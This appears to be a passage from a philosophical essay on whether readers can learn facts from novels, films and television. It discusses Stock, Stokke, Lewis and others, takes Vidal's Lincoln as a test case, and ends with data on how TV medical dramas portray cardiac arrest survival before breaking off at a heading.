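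One of Stock's examples comes from Karen Joy Fowler's novel *We Are All Completely Beside Ourselves*. The narrator remarks that animals have gone to court before, and that the Animal Liberation Front's first action in the United States was arguably the release of two dolphins from the University of Hawaii in 1977. The men responsible were charged with grand theft. Most readers will not have heard of the case, and the novel offers no evidence for it. But many sentences in history books also give unfamiliar names and dates without evidence, and readers take the author's word for them because they cannot check as they read. Stock sees no great difference between the two, since novelists and historians can both do research and ask readers to believe the results.

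Stock also argues that the testimony has to come from the real author. Some theorists interpret a novel by asking what a well-informed reader would suppose its author meant, and others by asking which reading makes it the best book. An author whom readers have constructed to interpret a novel has not researched the dolphins and cannot take responsibility for a mistake about them. Those theorists could accept that Fowler's own intentions determine what she testifies to, but they would then have to explain why readers interpret the same sentence one way when imagining what it describes and another way when believing it.

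Friend (2014) questioned whether beliefs that readers form in this way are safe, meaning that they could not easily have been false. Philosophers often illustrate the idea with an example from Alvin Goldman, in which a driver passes through countryside full of fake barns that look exactly like real ones. By chance the driver looks at the only real barn and thinks, "That's a barn." The belief is true, but the driver would have thought the same about any of the fakes. A true sentence in a novel may be like the real barn, because the invented sentences around it look just the same. Friend concluded that such beliefs can be safe, though not for Stock's reason.

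Stock answers that practiced readers, unlike the driver, can tell testimony in a novel from invention. Testimony usually comes in declarative sentences about people, places or organizations that readers have heard of or have some other reason to think are real. It fits with what they already know, and it would be useful or interesting if true. Stock adds that a sentence's truth is itself good evidence that it is testimony, since authors who include a truth plausibly want readers to believe it.

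Byatt's sentence does well by these standards, at least for a reader who has heard of the Fabians. But readers can use truth as a clue only when they already know the fact. Someone who wants to learn the date of the split from Byatt has to rely on the other clues alone.

In *Book Symposium*, a commentary on Stock's book, Langkau objects that authors often include truths without intending to inform anyone. Imagine a contemporary romance set in London, whose author lives there and finds it easiest to describe streets she knows. Someone planning a trip to London reads the book and picks up true beliefs about the city. On Stock's account, these beliefs are not justified by testimony, because the author did not mean to pass them on. Yet it seems the reader should be able to gain justified beliefs about London from the book. Langkau adds that Stock's account makes the reader's job harder. Besides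 separating truth from invention, readers must separate the truths the author wants them to believe from those she included for convenience, which gives them another chance to make a mistake.

Stock replied that the clues tend to occur together and that no single one is meant to be enough. Stock is confident that a practiced reader can reliably sense when an author wants to inform and when she is only adding realistic detail. Stock also asked why readers would need to tell the two apart, since they might get true beliefs from either.

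That question is a fair answer to the charge that Stock has made mistakes more likely. If a reader treats a piece of accurate local color as testimony, the resulting belief is still true. But if readers can safely believe accurate details whether or not the author meant to inform them, the author's intention matters less than Stock supposed. Readers seem to need evidence that the author got the details right, and an intention to inform is only one kind of such evidence.

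Readers get angry when a novel misleads them about real events, and Stock cites this anger as evidence that novelists intend to impart beliefs. But Stock also wants to show that the anger is sometimes justified, because novelists can give testimony. Stear, in a review of *Art and Belief*, the 2017 collection that contains Stock's essay, points out that this looks circular. The anger is decent evidence of what readers think novelists are doing, but it can't show that the readers are right.

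### Stokke's defeater

Stokke allows that novels may contain testimony and denies that this makes learning from them like learning from ordinary testimony. We can set out the argument in steps:

1. Authors make up many, and perhaps most, of the statements in works of fiction.
2. A made-up statement is at best accidentally true, so it is an unreliable guide to the facts even when it happens to be right.
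3. The fact that a statement appears in a work of fiction therefore undercuts the reader's support for believing it, though it gives no reason to think the statement false.
4. A reader who has no further evidence is therefore not justified in believing the statement, and so cannot come to know it.
5. Further evidence that the author did not make up this particular statement can restore the justification, and readers often have such evidence.
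6. The fact that somebody told you something is not in itself a reason to doubt it. Learning from statements in fiction is therefore fundamentally different from learning from testimony.

The second step relies on the case of Sue, who invented a story about her boss that happened to be true. The third step is the most important because it applies to every statement in a novel, including the researched ones. It applies to Byatt's sentence even if the sentence is non-accidentally true and Byatt was plainly asserting it, because the reader finds it among inventions and needs some reason to treat it differently. Stokke can also leave the dispute about assertion unsettled, since the defeater is the same whichever of the six positions is right.

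The argument covers only what particular statements communicate. Stokke takes no position on general lessons, such as the lesson of *A Christmas Carol* that greed leads to unhappiness, which no sentence in Dickens's book states.

Suppose someone reads *Wolf Hall* knowing that it is about Thomas Cromwell, but with only the vaguest idea who he was and no reason to think the novel realistic. This reader is not justified in believing, on the basis of the novel, that Cromwell's father was named Walter. Many novelists take great liberties with historical figures, as Seth Grahame-Smith does in *Abraham Lincoln, Vampire Hunter*, and some even give their subjects the wrong parents. Stokke does not deny that a reader could learn something about Lincoln from Grahame-Smith's novel, but the reader would need grounds for telling the facts from the inventions.

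An anonymous referee objected to Stokke that if being surrounded by made-up statements is a reason to doubt a statement, viewers should apparently doubt BBC News, because the BBC also broadcasts a great deal of drama. By the same reasoning, readers should doubt a book by Stephen Hawking because its publisher, Penguin, also publishes Iris Murdoch's novels.

Stokke replies that the viewer's source is the news program, not the BBC as a whole. Broadcasters mark the boundaries between programs with music, credits and presenters behind desks, so viewers know which claims belong to which program. Likewise, Hawking's readers rely on his book, not on everything Penguin prints. The defeater arises only within a work that contains many made-up statements. Stokke accepts that it would apply to *The Onion*, the satirical newspaper, and perhaps to some broadcasters that pose as news.

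This is a good reply, but it leaves open why we should treat the whole work as the source. If we can narrow the source from a broadcaster to a program, we might also narrow it from a novel to the background claims in that novel. Most statements in *The Children's Book* may be made up, but it doesn't follow that most of its statements about real organizations are. Stokke would presumably answer that the BBC separates its news from its drama, while novelists mix facts with inventions. That is usually true, but Currie and colleagues mention an exception, Victor Hugo's *Notre-Dame de Paris*. Hugo meant many of its passages to inform readers about the history and condition of the cathedral, and these passages influenced its later restoration. Readers can tell fairly easily when he stops telling the story and starts lecturing. The more clearly an author separates such passages from the story, the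 more they resemble a news program and the less reason we have to doubt them.

### Whether knowing the genre is enough

Stokke requires little further evidence. It can be enough to know that the Fabian Society existed, that *The Children's Book* is a historical novel, and that various socialist organizations were emerging in Britain in the late nineteenth century. The novel supplies the date the Fabians broke away, 1884, and this background knowledge gives readers reason to think that Byatt didn't make it up. If readers needed independent confirmation of the date, they could never learn it from Byatt, because they would already have it from somewhere else.

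So knowing the genre counts, and most readers know it before they open the book. Stokke's conclusion is therefore much less skeptical than it first appears. Stokke agrees that readers very often learn such facts from novels.

Knowing the genre is probably not always enough. Historical novels have a reputation for getting major events right, but a blacksmith's name and the founding date of a small political society are minor details. Historical novelists also vary in how much they invent. Stokke lists genre alongside other evidence and says that how much evidence a reader needs depends on the case. It seems reasonable to ask for more when a detail is so minor that the author could have changed it without complaint, or when changing it would have improved the plot.

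Stock, too, requires readers to have evidence. To recognize testimony, they must make reasonable assumptions about the author's intentions, based on the kind of clues that Stokke would count as further evidence. A reader who has never heard of the Fabians, and knows only that *The Children's Book* is a novel, is unlikely to be justified on either account, but one who knows that it is a historical novel about a period with a real Fabian Society will probably be justified on both. Stock and Stokke will agree about most readers and most sentences.

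Stock requires evidence that the author wants readers to believe the claim, while Stokke requires evidence that the author did not make it up. In the case of Langkau's London romance, a reader who has reason to think that the author described the real city can meet Stokke's requirement even if the author never meant to teach anyone about London. Stokke's requirement seems better here, since it explains why the traveler's beliefs are justified without our having to guess what the author wanted.

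They also differ about whether the result is ordinary testimony. Stock could argue that listeners always need some background knowledge before they can take a speaker's word. For example, you are not justified in believing a friend if you cannot tell whether the friend is joking. On this view, knowledge of the genre helps readers find the testimony, and they then rely on the author as they would on any other speaker. Stokke would reply that readers of novels have to start by assuming that much of what they read is made up, whereas people do not have to start by assuming that their friends are joking.

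How strong that reply is depends on a long-standing disagreement about testimony. Anti-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to, so for them testimony contrasts sharply with fiction. Reductionists, who follow David Hume, hold that we always need positive evidence, such as evidence that the speaker is reliable. Since they require evidence for testimony as well as for fiction, the contrast is less obvious. Stokke responds that, for a reductionist, being told something counts for nothing by itself, whereas its appearing in fiction counts against believing it. But an undercutting defeater removes support, and on the reductionist view a statement with no evidence behind it has no support to remove. The contrast that remains is mainly in what evidence is sufficient. General experience that people tend to tell the truth may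 be enough to justify trusting a passer-by about when the museum closes, but it is not enough to justify trusting a novel about the Fabians.

In an early reply to Stokke, Levy (2025, an undergraduate thesis) argues that moral truths survive the default defeater but factual claims do not. If so, readers could learn moral truths from fiction the way they learn from direct testimony. This does not affect Stokke's conclusion about Byatt and Mantel, because dates and names are factual claims.

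### Whether an indirect message can be testimony

Another objection to the idea that novelists testify comes from the philosophy of language. In *Stating and Insinuating*, Fricker (2012) argues that people take full responsibility for the truth of a message only when they state it explicitly. Fricker is discussing communication in general, but García-Carpintero explains how the argument applies to fiction. A novelist is primarily making up a story, so if she also informs readers about the real world, she does so indirectly.

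García-Carpintero illustrates the idea with a conversation. Peter, who is about to book a table for dinner, asks Sally whether John will join them, and Sally replies that John has had dinner. She has stated that John has eaten and only hinted that he won't be coming. Fricker argues that Sally has not asserted the hint, because it is too ambiguous for her to commit herself to it fully, and because Peter chose to draw the inference and so is responsible for it.

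The worry about ambiguity has little force against Byatt's sentence, because the reader may wonder whether Byatt is vouching for the date but not which date she means. Even Mantel's readers, who have to infer the name, are unlikely to arrive at any but Walter. Some hints in ordinary conversation are just as clear. García-Carpintero discusses an example from the philosopher Mitchell Green, in which one detective tells another that the culprit is either Jones or Smith and later, after examining more evidence, adds that it was not Jones. The detective never says that Smith did it, but is surely committed to that claim.

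The point about responsibility is more troubling. Viebahn mentions that English-language novels usually carry a notice on the copyright page that the book is a work of fiction. If a reader complained that a date was wrong, the novelist could point to that notice and say that nobody had asked the reader to believe the date, an excuse a historian would not have.

García-Carpintero (2019), in *Assertions in Fictions*, argues that novelists can still be responsible, because the conventions of a genre can turn an invitation to imagine something into an indirect assertion of it. A reader can apply this reasoning to Fowler's sentence about the dolphins. By inviting readers to imagine these events, Fowler commits herself to the novel's being worth imagining. It is a serious novel with animal rights as one of its themes, and it would not be worth imagining in the way she intends unless the facts that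 frame its moral questions were true. So she also commits herself to those facts, and readers would be right to criticize her if nobody had released any dolphins.

That reasoning works well for Fowler, but García-Carpintero also applies the account to Ian Fleming's *Thunderball*. Fleming describes New Providence, the island that contains the capital of the Bahamas, as a drab slab of land fringed with beautiful beaches. A James Bond thriller would be about as much fun to imagine if the real beaches were ugly, so it is harder to infer from the book's aims that Fleming was committed to the truth about them. Many readers will believe him anyway, and they may be right to. If they are, it is probably because they think he had seen the place, whether or not he was vouching for his description.

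### Relying on what the author believes

In *Truth and Trust in Fiction*, Ichino and Currie (2017) explain this kind of case without requiring testimony. As with Tolstoy's doorbell, readers infer from the text what the author believes and rely on the author to be right. This also answers Fricker, because it does not matter whether the author has taken responsibility for the message if she has not told the reader anything.

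García-Carpintero applies the same account to two films, *Leviathan* (2014), from Russia, and *A Touch of Sin* (2013), from China. The critic Ian Buruma praised them for revealing those societies more precisely than anything he had seen in print. A viewer may reasonably suppose that the filmmakers know the countries they live in and that the films reflect this knowledge.

The inference has two parts, and either can fail. The author may have written something she doesn't believe, because it suited the story. Or she may believe it and be wrong, as Doyle perhaps was about the snake. Ichino and Currie themselves describe such inferences as "precarious". They also argue that trust helps readers less than it helps people in other settings. Trust can make what people tell one another more reliable, presumably because a speaker takes more care when she knows someone is depending on her. A novelist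 doesn't know most of her readers and may have no idea which details they will depend on.

Stokke's defeater therefore applies here too. When authors make things up, what they write is no longer a sign of what they believe, so a reader needs some reason to think the detail in question was not invented. The account suggests where readers might find one. An author is unlikely to have invented a detail that does nothing for the plot and that she hardly thought about, such as Tolstoy's doorbell. The name of Cromwell's father is similar in one respect. The opening scene would be just as violent if he were called Thomas or Henry, so Mantel had little to gain from changing it.

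Ichino and Currie suggest that authors usually convey facts in this unplanned way and values more deliberately. As Stear explains their view, a storyteller will tend to fit a story to the local geography automatically, but will probably be aware of fitting it to a personal vision of love. The difference matters because only what an author deliberately expresses could be testimony. Stear is not convinced, and points to Crichton's *State of Fear*, which deliberately dramatizes its author's views about climate change, a factual matter. Authors can also convey values without noticing, when they repeat attitudes that are common in their society. Byatt's sentence supports Stear's criticism, since it is hard to see how anyone could write down the year of a political split without meaning to. It seems better to decide case by case, since Byatt's date may well be testimony and Tolstoy's doorbell almost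 certainly isn't.

### Anne Boleyn's trial and Anne Boleyn's character

Readers who rely in this way on Mantel's *Bring Up the Bodies*, the sequel to *Wolf Hall*, can come to believe both that Anne Boleyn stood trial for treason and that she was a malign person. Stokke's defeater applies equally to both beliefs because they come from the same author and book, but only the first belief's justification is easy to restore.

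Currie and colleagues doubt that even the belief about the trial rests on testimony. Mantel was probably not trying to inform anyone of the trial, since she may have assumed that readers already knew about it or not cared whether they did. But readers have good evidence that she did not invent it, from both the conventions of the historical novel and her remark in a 2017 lecture that her novels "closely track the historical record". That remark is also evidence that she gives the real name of Cromwell's father, a detail too small for the conventions of the genre to guarantee.

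It does not help with Boleyn's character, on which the record is unclear and Mantel felt free to speculate. Readers might still take the portrait as Mantel's real opinion. Perhaps it is, but the second part of Ichino and Currie's inference fails, because she had no better evidence about Boleyn's motives than historians have. Readers also can't check the portrait as easily as they could check the date of the trial.

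The two conditions for non-accidental truth give the same result. If Boleyn had never stood trial, the records would have been different, and Mantel would have written a different novel. But if Boleyn had been kinder than the character in the book, in ways that left no trace in the records, Mantel could have written every scene as she did. Currie and colleagues accept that the portrait may be correct. A reader who believed it would then be right, but only by luck, as Bob was about Sue's boss.

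## The Imitation Game and Lincoln: what authors owe readers who trust them

When Hilary Mantel said in a lecture that her novels closely track the historical record, she gave readers evidence about how she worked. She also made a commitment to them, and if she had invented Anne Boleyn's trial, they could fairly have complained that she had misled them. Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, describes an understanding of this kind between author and readers, in which what is true in the fiction, "on general questions if not on particulars", does not depart from what the author takes to be the truth.

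Lewis adds that an understanding can also cover particular facts. He imagines an insider's political exposé with characters named "Nicksen" and "Hague". Readers would expect it to be accurate about what Richard Nixon and Alexander Haig did, not just about how governments work.

The understanding connects the story only to the author's beliefs. To get from there to the facts, readers also have to know that the author is well informed. Their reasoning has three steps:

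1. The claim is true in the story.
2. The understanding covers claims of this kind, so the author believes it.
3. The author is well informed about such matters, so the claim is probably true.

Lewis warns that authors may be mistaken, in which case the third step fails, or may want to deceive readers who rely on the understanding, in which case the second step fails. Lewis's phrase "the supposed understanding" suggests another danger, which is that readers may think an author has agreed to keep to the facts when there is no such agreement.

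Readers who learn about doorbells from *Anna Karenina* also rely on what Tolstoy believed. But he made no promise about doorbells, unlike the author Lewis describes, who has a "side of the bargain" to keep.

### Genre, prefaces and publicity

Authors and readers rarely negotiate what their understanding covers, so readers have to infer it from other evidence, much of which comes from genre. Hazlett and Mag Uidhir (2011), in *Unrealistic Fictions*, use the term "similarity class" for the claims on which audiences can assume that a story's world matches ours. For *The Lord of the Rings*, the class includes claims about what human-like bodies need, so readers can assume that the hobbit Frodo has to breathe and eat. It does not include claims about banking. If Frodo withdrew two hundred euros from a cash machine, readers would be startled, but they would not accuse Tolkien of making a mistake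 about banks.

Hazlett and Mag Uidhir then state two principles:

- Import: if a claim is in the similarity class and true in reality, audiences are warranted in imagining that it is true in the story, other things being equal.
- Export: if a claim is in the similarity class and true in the story, audiences are warranted in believing that it is true in reality, other things being equal.

They call this warrant an "invitation", but nobody needs to have intended it. If a knowledgeable local tells a driver there is a gas station around the corner, the driver can reasonably believe it is open, even if the local did not mean to suggest that. So Export applies to many stories whose authors did not set out to teach anything.

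Hazlett and Mag Uidhir derive Export from Import because similarity is symmetric. If the story's world resembles ours in its medicine, then ours resembles the story's. This is true, but we still need Lewis's condition that the author is well informed. A reader of a medical thriller may have good reason to think its author was supposed to get the medicine right, without having any reason to think the author knew any medicine.

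Genre also affects how much care readers can expect. Frederik Pohl's novel *Gateway* gets the physics of black holes wrong, but the black hole is mainly a plot device in a story about one man's guilt. Larry Niven's story "Neutron Star" is hard science fiction, a genre in which real science is part of the subject. Hazlett and Mag Uidhir argue that an error about tidal forces would be a worse artistic flaw in Niven's story than Pohl's error is in *Gateway*. Readers therefore have more reason to trust Niven about tides than Pohl about black holes, since Niven had more reason to check.

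Some authors make the understanding explicit. In the preface to *Family Lexicon*, which Marsili quotes, Natalia Ginzburg writes, "I haven't invented a thing". But a preface can also be part of the pretense, as in *Robinson Crusoe* (1719), which Daniel Defoe's preface presents as a true history. *Novel Assertions* (Dixon 2022) discusses the philosopher James Mahon's view that Defoe was not really affirming this. On Mahon's view, Defoe was protecting the book from the prejudice, common at the time, that only factual works could convey important truths. Even so, a reader who believed the preface would have thought Crusoe was a real person.

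Notes are harder to misread. William Safire's *Freedom* (1987), a novel about Abraham Lincoln and the Civil War, has 147 pages of sources and commentary, which Safire called the "Underbook". He told *American Heritage* that he chose this over footnotes to make clear that the book was a novel. He also told readers, as a rule of thumb, that scenes about war or politics are fact and scenes about romance are fiction. The historian C. Vann Woodward, reviewing *Freedom* in *The New York Review of Books* in 1987, found this unhelpful because Safire's lovers go to bed discussing presidential war powers. Woodward was more impressed by the notes, and estimated that the book had at most about one blunder per hundred pages, fewer than many historians make. Safire's omissions troubled him more. The novel never mentions Frederick Douglass, the leading Black abolitionist, and a reader could check every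 sentence against the notes without discovering this.

Publicity can make readers trust a book more than they should. Alex Haley said he had spent twelve years and traveled half a million miles researching *Roots*, his account of his family's history. He described the book as a mixture of what he knew had happened and what he felt had plausibly happened. According to Woodward, historians and genealogists examined the genealogy and discredited it.

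Publicity can also lower expectations. Michael Hirst, who created the television series *The Tudors*, said that it was meant as an entertaining soap opera, not as history. Hazlett and Mag Uidhir suggest that audiences might therefore treat it as a period drama loosely inspired by Henry VIII. But only viewers who know of Hirst's remark can adjust this way. The rest see a series about real people, and may well believe that Henry had one sister, who married the king of Portugal, when in fact he had two sisters and neither married a Portuguese king.

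### Gore Vidal's Lincoln

Gore Vidal's *Lincoln* (1984), a novel about Lincoln's presidency, is a good test of these ideas because Vidal promised his readers a great deal and historians checked the book. Friend (2006) argues in *Narrating the Truth (More or Less)* that the novel is an excellent source of historical knowledge, at least for readers who know something about Vidal's methods.

Vidal tells the story through people around Lincoln, including his secretary John Hay and the Treasury secretary Salmon Chase. He describes their private thoughts but never Lincoln's. He invented some minor characters and rearranged a few events. He also made up an early life for David Herold, a conspirator in Lincoln's assassination whose youth historians know very little about. But Vidal never put Lincoln in the same room as an invented character, and he kept to the real chronology of Lincoln's activities.

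In his afterword to *Lincoln*, Gore Vidal lists what he invented and assures readers that the principal characters "said and did pretty much what I have them saying and doing". In a letter to *The New York Review of Books* in April 1988, he wrote that the Lincoln scholar David Herbert Donald had checked the manuscript and that a professional researcher had corrected names, dates and "agreed-upon facts".

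This understanding covers particular details as well as general questions. Friend gives the example of Blue Mass, a laxative that Lincoln takes in the novel and also took in real life. Readers who know only how historical novels usually work might accept that Washington was a swamp in the early 1860s but assume that Vidal made up the laxative. Readers who know how Vidal worked can believe both. Friend says that "I read it in Gore Vidal's novel *Lincoln*" is a good reason to believe something about historical people, even though "I read it in a novel" generally is not.

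Friend adds that "I read it in a work of nonfiction" is not generally a good reason either. *Unrealistic Fictions*, for example, is a careful philosophy paper, but it says that Henry VIII's sister Margaret married the king of France, when his other sister, Mary, did.

Friend assumes for the sake of argument that Vidal was reliable wherever he did not deliberately invent. Several historians denied that he was. Woodward quoted the Lincoln biographer Richard Current, who thought Vidal "wrong on big as well as little matters", and Roy Basler, the editor of Lincoln's collected works, who estimated that more than half the book could not have happened as Vidal told it. Basler's figure is hard to interpret. Vidal complained that Basler had not said which half he meant, and the figure may include private conversations that no sensible reader would take as a transcript.

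One of Current's objections was to the novel's statement that General Ulysses S. Grant "had gone into the saddlery business, where he had attractively failed". Current said that Grant had only been an employee. Vidal replied that the line was an offhand remark by a character. The narrator gives Hay's thoughts without attributing them to him, a technique critics call free indirect discourse. Readers who recognize it will not take the remark as Vidal's own view of Grant.

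In *The New York Review of Books* that August, Current answered that Vidal was responsible for what his characters say because he had put the words in their mouths. That goes too far, because people in the 1860s were often wrong about one another and an accurate novel has to show this. But Vidal tells almost the whole story through his characters, so if his defense means he is never responsible for what they think, his assurances in the afterword are worth much less.

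Their disagreement about slavery was more serious. Vidal held that Lincoln was still planning in April 1865, the month of his death, to settle freed slaves outside the United States. As evidence he cited Current's own 1958 book, which reported a March 1865 conversation on the subject "if the somewhat dubious Ben Butler is to be believed". Current replied that the historian Mark Neely had shown in 1979 that this conversation never took place.

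If Current was right, Vidal made the kind of honest mistake that Lewis warned about. He wrote what he believed, but his evidence was out of date before the novel appeared. Someone who read the afterword in 1984 and knew that Donald had checked the manuscript would have been entitled to believe Vidal, but would have been wrong.

The book's reputation also carried over to a television adaptation, *Gore Vidal's Lincoln*, which NBC broadcast in 1988. Harold Holzer, who reviewed it for *The New York Times*, reported that the producers had moved a speech from Lincoln's secretary to Lincoln's wife, Mary, because the actress playing her wanted more lines. When Holzer told Vidal about the change, Vidal said that Mary Lincoln would never have said or even thought such a thing. Yet he confirmed that he had read and approved the script. Viewers who trusted the series because of Vidal's name were relying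 on care he had taken only with the book.

### Two complaints about films

Current wrote that he would hardly have been justified in listing Vidal's errors if Vidal had printed a disclaimer instead of claiming to write authentic history. Film audiences usually have no afterword to consult, so they have to rely more on genre.

García-Carpintero discusses two complaints by critics. Christian Caryl called *The Imitation Game* (2014), a film biography of the mathematician and wartime codebreaker Alan Turing, "a bizarre departure from the historical record". Salman Rushdie said that *Slumdog Millionaire*, in which a young man from the slums of Mumbai wins a fortune on a quiz show, "piles impossibility on impossibility". Nobody complains that "Hansel and Gretel" departs from the historical record, but García-Carpintero points out that such complaints about films like these make sense if audiences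 can expect to learn about the real world from them.

Hazlett and Mag Uidhir propose that such films are flawed because they are unrealistic, and that a fiction is unrealistic to the extent that Export warrants audiences in believing something false. They reject the obvious suggestion that a fiction is unrealistic when it depicts unlikely events. In *Fearless* (1993), for example, a man survives a plane crash, but the film treats his survival as close to miraculous, so it gives nobody a false idea of the odds.

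On this account, the hero's winning streak does not make *Slumdog Millionaire* unrealistic, because other characters find it incredible and the police suspect him of cheating. Rushdie's complaint is stronger if it applies to things the film presents as normal in Mumbai, since viewers who have never been there could easily believe them.

Caryl's complaint is more straightforward, since viewers of a film biography expect to learn particular facts about its subject. Its seriousness depends on which facts the film changes. Hazlett and Mag Uidhir make a similar distinction about *The Tudors*. They consider it a minor flaw in a historical drama that the royal family rides in wheeled carriages long before it really did. They consider it more serious that Cardinal Wolsey kills himself in prison, because the real Wolsey died of an illness on his way to answer charges of treason. By this standard,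 a film about Turing only stretches the understanding with its audience if it gets the furniture wrong, but breaks it if it is wrong about what Turing did or what kind of man he was. Caryl's words suggest that *The Imitation Game* is wrong in this more serious way.

Hazlett and Mag Uidhir also argue that every unrealistic fiction is inconsistent. Their argument, applied to Henry's sisters, goes as follows:

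1. In *The Tudors*, Henry has one sister. If claims about his family are in the similarity class, Export warrants viewers in believing that he really had one.
2. When a claim is in the similarity class, so is its denial. The claim that Henry did not have just one sister is therefore in the class too.
3. That claim is true in reality, so Import warrants viewers in imagining that it is true in the series.
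4. Viewers therefore have to imagine both that Henry has one sister and that he does not.

They call this "import-export inconsistency". The third step is doubtful. Import holds only if other things are equal, and Hazlett and Mag Uidhir themselves say that audiences assume a match "unless the fiction says or implies otherwise". *The Tudors* depicts Henry's family differently, so viewers should imagine that he has one sister. The series still conflicts with what viewers had reason to expect from a historical drama, and that is enough to explain why people complain, without any contradiction in the story.

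Sometimes the right response is to revise the expectation. *Vengeance Is Mine* (1979), a Japanese film about a real murderer, ends with his father and wife throwing his cremated remains from a mountain, and the remains hang in midair. Viewers can call this unrealistic or decide that the film was never meant to match reality about gravity. Neither response leaves them with a false belief, because they already know how gravity works. But most people who see a film about Turing don't know his life well enough to notice when they should revise their expectations.

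### Whether a novelist can lie

Critics sometimes accuse filmmakers of lying. The journalist Masha Gessen wrote that HBO's series *Chernobyl* crossed "the line from conjuring a fiction to creating a lie". Marsili takes the accusation literally and asks whether a work of fiction can contain lies.

Liars say things they believe to be false, but so do novelists. A definition of lying therefore needs a further condition. Some philosophers say that liars must intend to deceive, and others that they must assert what they say.

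Intending to deceive does not seem to be enough to make a statement a lie. In *Fight Club*, Chuck Palahniuk's narrator describes meeting Tyler on a beach, and Palahniuk wants readers to believe it, although the two turn out to be the same person. This is a plot twist, not a lie. We can't explain the difference by saying that liars must deceive people about the real world, because, as Marsili observes, you can lie to a friend about how *Moby-Dick* ends.

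Sentences about real events are harder cases. In *Les Misérables*, Victor Hugo interrupts the story with a long account of the Battle of Waterloo, in which he correctly says that Napoleon was an artillery officer. Marsili imagines Hugo writing instead that Napoleon never trained as one, knowing this to be false and hoping that readers would blame Napoleon's defeat on his lack of training.

Dixon's argument implies that this would be a lie, because the sentence would be an assertion. Mahon, who denies that novels contain assertions, says that people who assert something present it as true, are open to criticism if it is false, and state it explicitly. Dixon replies that novelists sometimes meet all three conditions. Hugo's imagined sentence seems to meet them.

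Marsili argues that it would be misleading but not a lie, and supports this with a test. You would contradict yourself if you said in a serious conversation that Napoleon never trained as an artillery officer, then added that you did not mean to suggest it was true. You could add this without contradiction if you had said only that your history professor told you so, because you might have been making fun of the professor. Hugo could also add it without contradiction, though perhaps dishonestly, by explaining that he had included the detail for color.

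Marsili also thinks Mahon's conditions are too weak. People who assert something guarantee its truth and have to defend it or take it back if challenged. In Marsili's view, novelists do not guarantee that any particular sentence is true, and readers have to infer from context and genre which parts of a novel are meant to match reality.

Marsili accepts that the test is not conclusive, and Dixon could reply that Hugo did guarantee what he wrote about Waterloo. An author can also give up the excuse in advance, as Ginzburg did when she wrote that she had invented nothing. She could not then have defended a false detail as added color. Marsili treats books like hers as borderline between fiction and nonfiction, about which the theory makes no prediction.

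Vidal's book is easier to divide, because the afterword is not part of the story. Vidal says there that his characters did "pretty much" what he described. If he had known that this was false, he would have been lying, even if every false sentence in the novel itself was only misleading.

The conclusion that novelists cannot lie gives readers little protection. Marsili (2022) argues in *Fictions that Purport to Tell the Truth* that novelists can still communicate indirectly that what they recount is true. Many philosophers think that misleading people is as bad as lying to them, and a novelist who misleads readers can more easily deny it.

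### Why readers resist some moral claims

Readers are much less trusting about morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Walton's version of the story in which killing a baby girl is right. Most readers will accept that the mother, Giselda, killed her baby in the story, but not that she was right to.

Gendler traces this to an unwillingness to export. She first argues that readers can imagine even impossible things, such as a story in which twelve both is and is not the sum of five and seven. So even if Giselda could not possibly be right, that would not explain why readers balk. Gendler thinks they balk because, when they read that Giselda was right, they stop treating this as part of the story and take it as the author's own opinion. On this view, their resistance is a sign that they think someone is offering them a moral claim to export.

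Other explanations do not involve export. Walton suspects that readers cannot imagine Giselda being right, because whether an act is right depends on facts about the act, and they cannot imagine that dependence being different. Stock suggested in 2005 that the sentence lacks context, and that readers might accept it if girls in Giselda's town faced a life of slavery. By 2017 Stock had moved closer to Gendler's view, holding that readers resist because the narrator is asking them to believe that such an act would be right if it really happened, and they already believe the opposite. Gendler had revised the original account in 2006 to put less weight on what readers want. Resistance is therefore only suggestive evidence that readers take a claim as meant for export.

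Even if Gendler was right the first time, resistance protects readers only from claims they already reject. Nobody feels resistance when they read that Grant failed in the saddlery business. *The Clansman*, a 1905 novel that romanticized the Ku Klux Klan, contains historical inaccuracies that, according to Marsili, some commentators believe were deliberate. A reader could be disgusted by the novel's praise of the Klan and still form a false idea of what happened in the South after the Civil War.

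### Judging the reader and judging the author

If Current was right about Lincoln's plans for freed slaves, the reader who trusted Vidal ended up with a false belief but was entitled to hold it, and Vidal was careless at worst.

Readers of Hugo's imagined sentence would also be entitled to their false belief. The Waterloo chapter reads like history, and Hugo clearly wanted readers to take it that way. In Stokke's terms, this is evidence that Hugo did not invent what he says there, so it can defeat the doubt that readers should normally have about statements in a novel. Readers would have equally good evidence if Hugo were deceiving them, since they would have no way to tell. Hugo would be to blame for their mistake, even if Marsili is right that he had asserted nothing.

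E. L. Doctorow's novel *Ragtime* is full of real people, but Friend describes what they do in it as pure invention. Someone who knew only that the characters were real, but believed it all, would not be entitled to those beliefs and could not fairly blame Doctorow unless he had given readers some reason to think the events were real.

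## Cardiac arrest on television: how accuracy varies with the kind of claim

Whether readers are entitled to believe a claim in fiction depends partly on how often claims of that kind are true in similar works. For novels like *Freedom* and *Lincoln*, the evidence is mostly critics' estimates, such as Woodward's figure of one blunder per hundred pages. The evidence for medical drama is better, because researchers have watched hundreds of episodes and recorded what happens when a character's heart stops.

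In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood. Rescuers perform cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), compressing the chest to keep blood moving, and may add breaths, drugs and electric shocks. Viewers who see this on television can form beliefs about which drug doctors use, how fast to press, who usually suffers an arrest and how often patients live.

### The 1996 count

*Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation on Television* (Diem, Lantos and Tulsky, 1996), a paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, examined 97 episodes of three American programs: the whole 1994–95 season of the hospital dramas *ER* and *Chicago Hope*, and 50 episodes of *Rescue 911*, which re-enacted real emergencies. The episodes showed 60 resuscitations. Forty-six of the patients (77%) survived the arrest itself, whereas the highest rate in the medical literature was 40%.

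It is less clear how many patients lived to leave the hospital. Diem and colleagues put the figure at 67%, but this assumes that 18 patients on *ER* survived after the series stopped following them. Only 22 patients (37%) definitely went home, and 18 of those were on *Rescue 911*. Without *Rescue 911*, which isn't fiction, 42 resuscitations remain. Four of these patients (10%) definitely went home, or 22 (52%) if all the unresolved patients lived.

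Real long-term survival rates ranged from 2% to 30% for arrests outside a hospital and from 6.5% to 15% for arrests inside one. The dramas' long-term survival rate is probably nearer 52% than 10%, since the staff on *ER* usually treated the resuscitation as a success. Even so, the 1996 data are stronger evidence that the dramas exaggerated immediate survival than that they exaggerated long-term survival.

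The patients on television also differed from real ones. About two thirds were children, teenagers or young adults, and only 28% of the arrests began with a heart problem, compared with 75% to 95% in reality. Diem and colleagues admit that this makes the comparison "problematic", because a young drowning victim and an old man with heart disease have different chances of survival.

### Later counts

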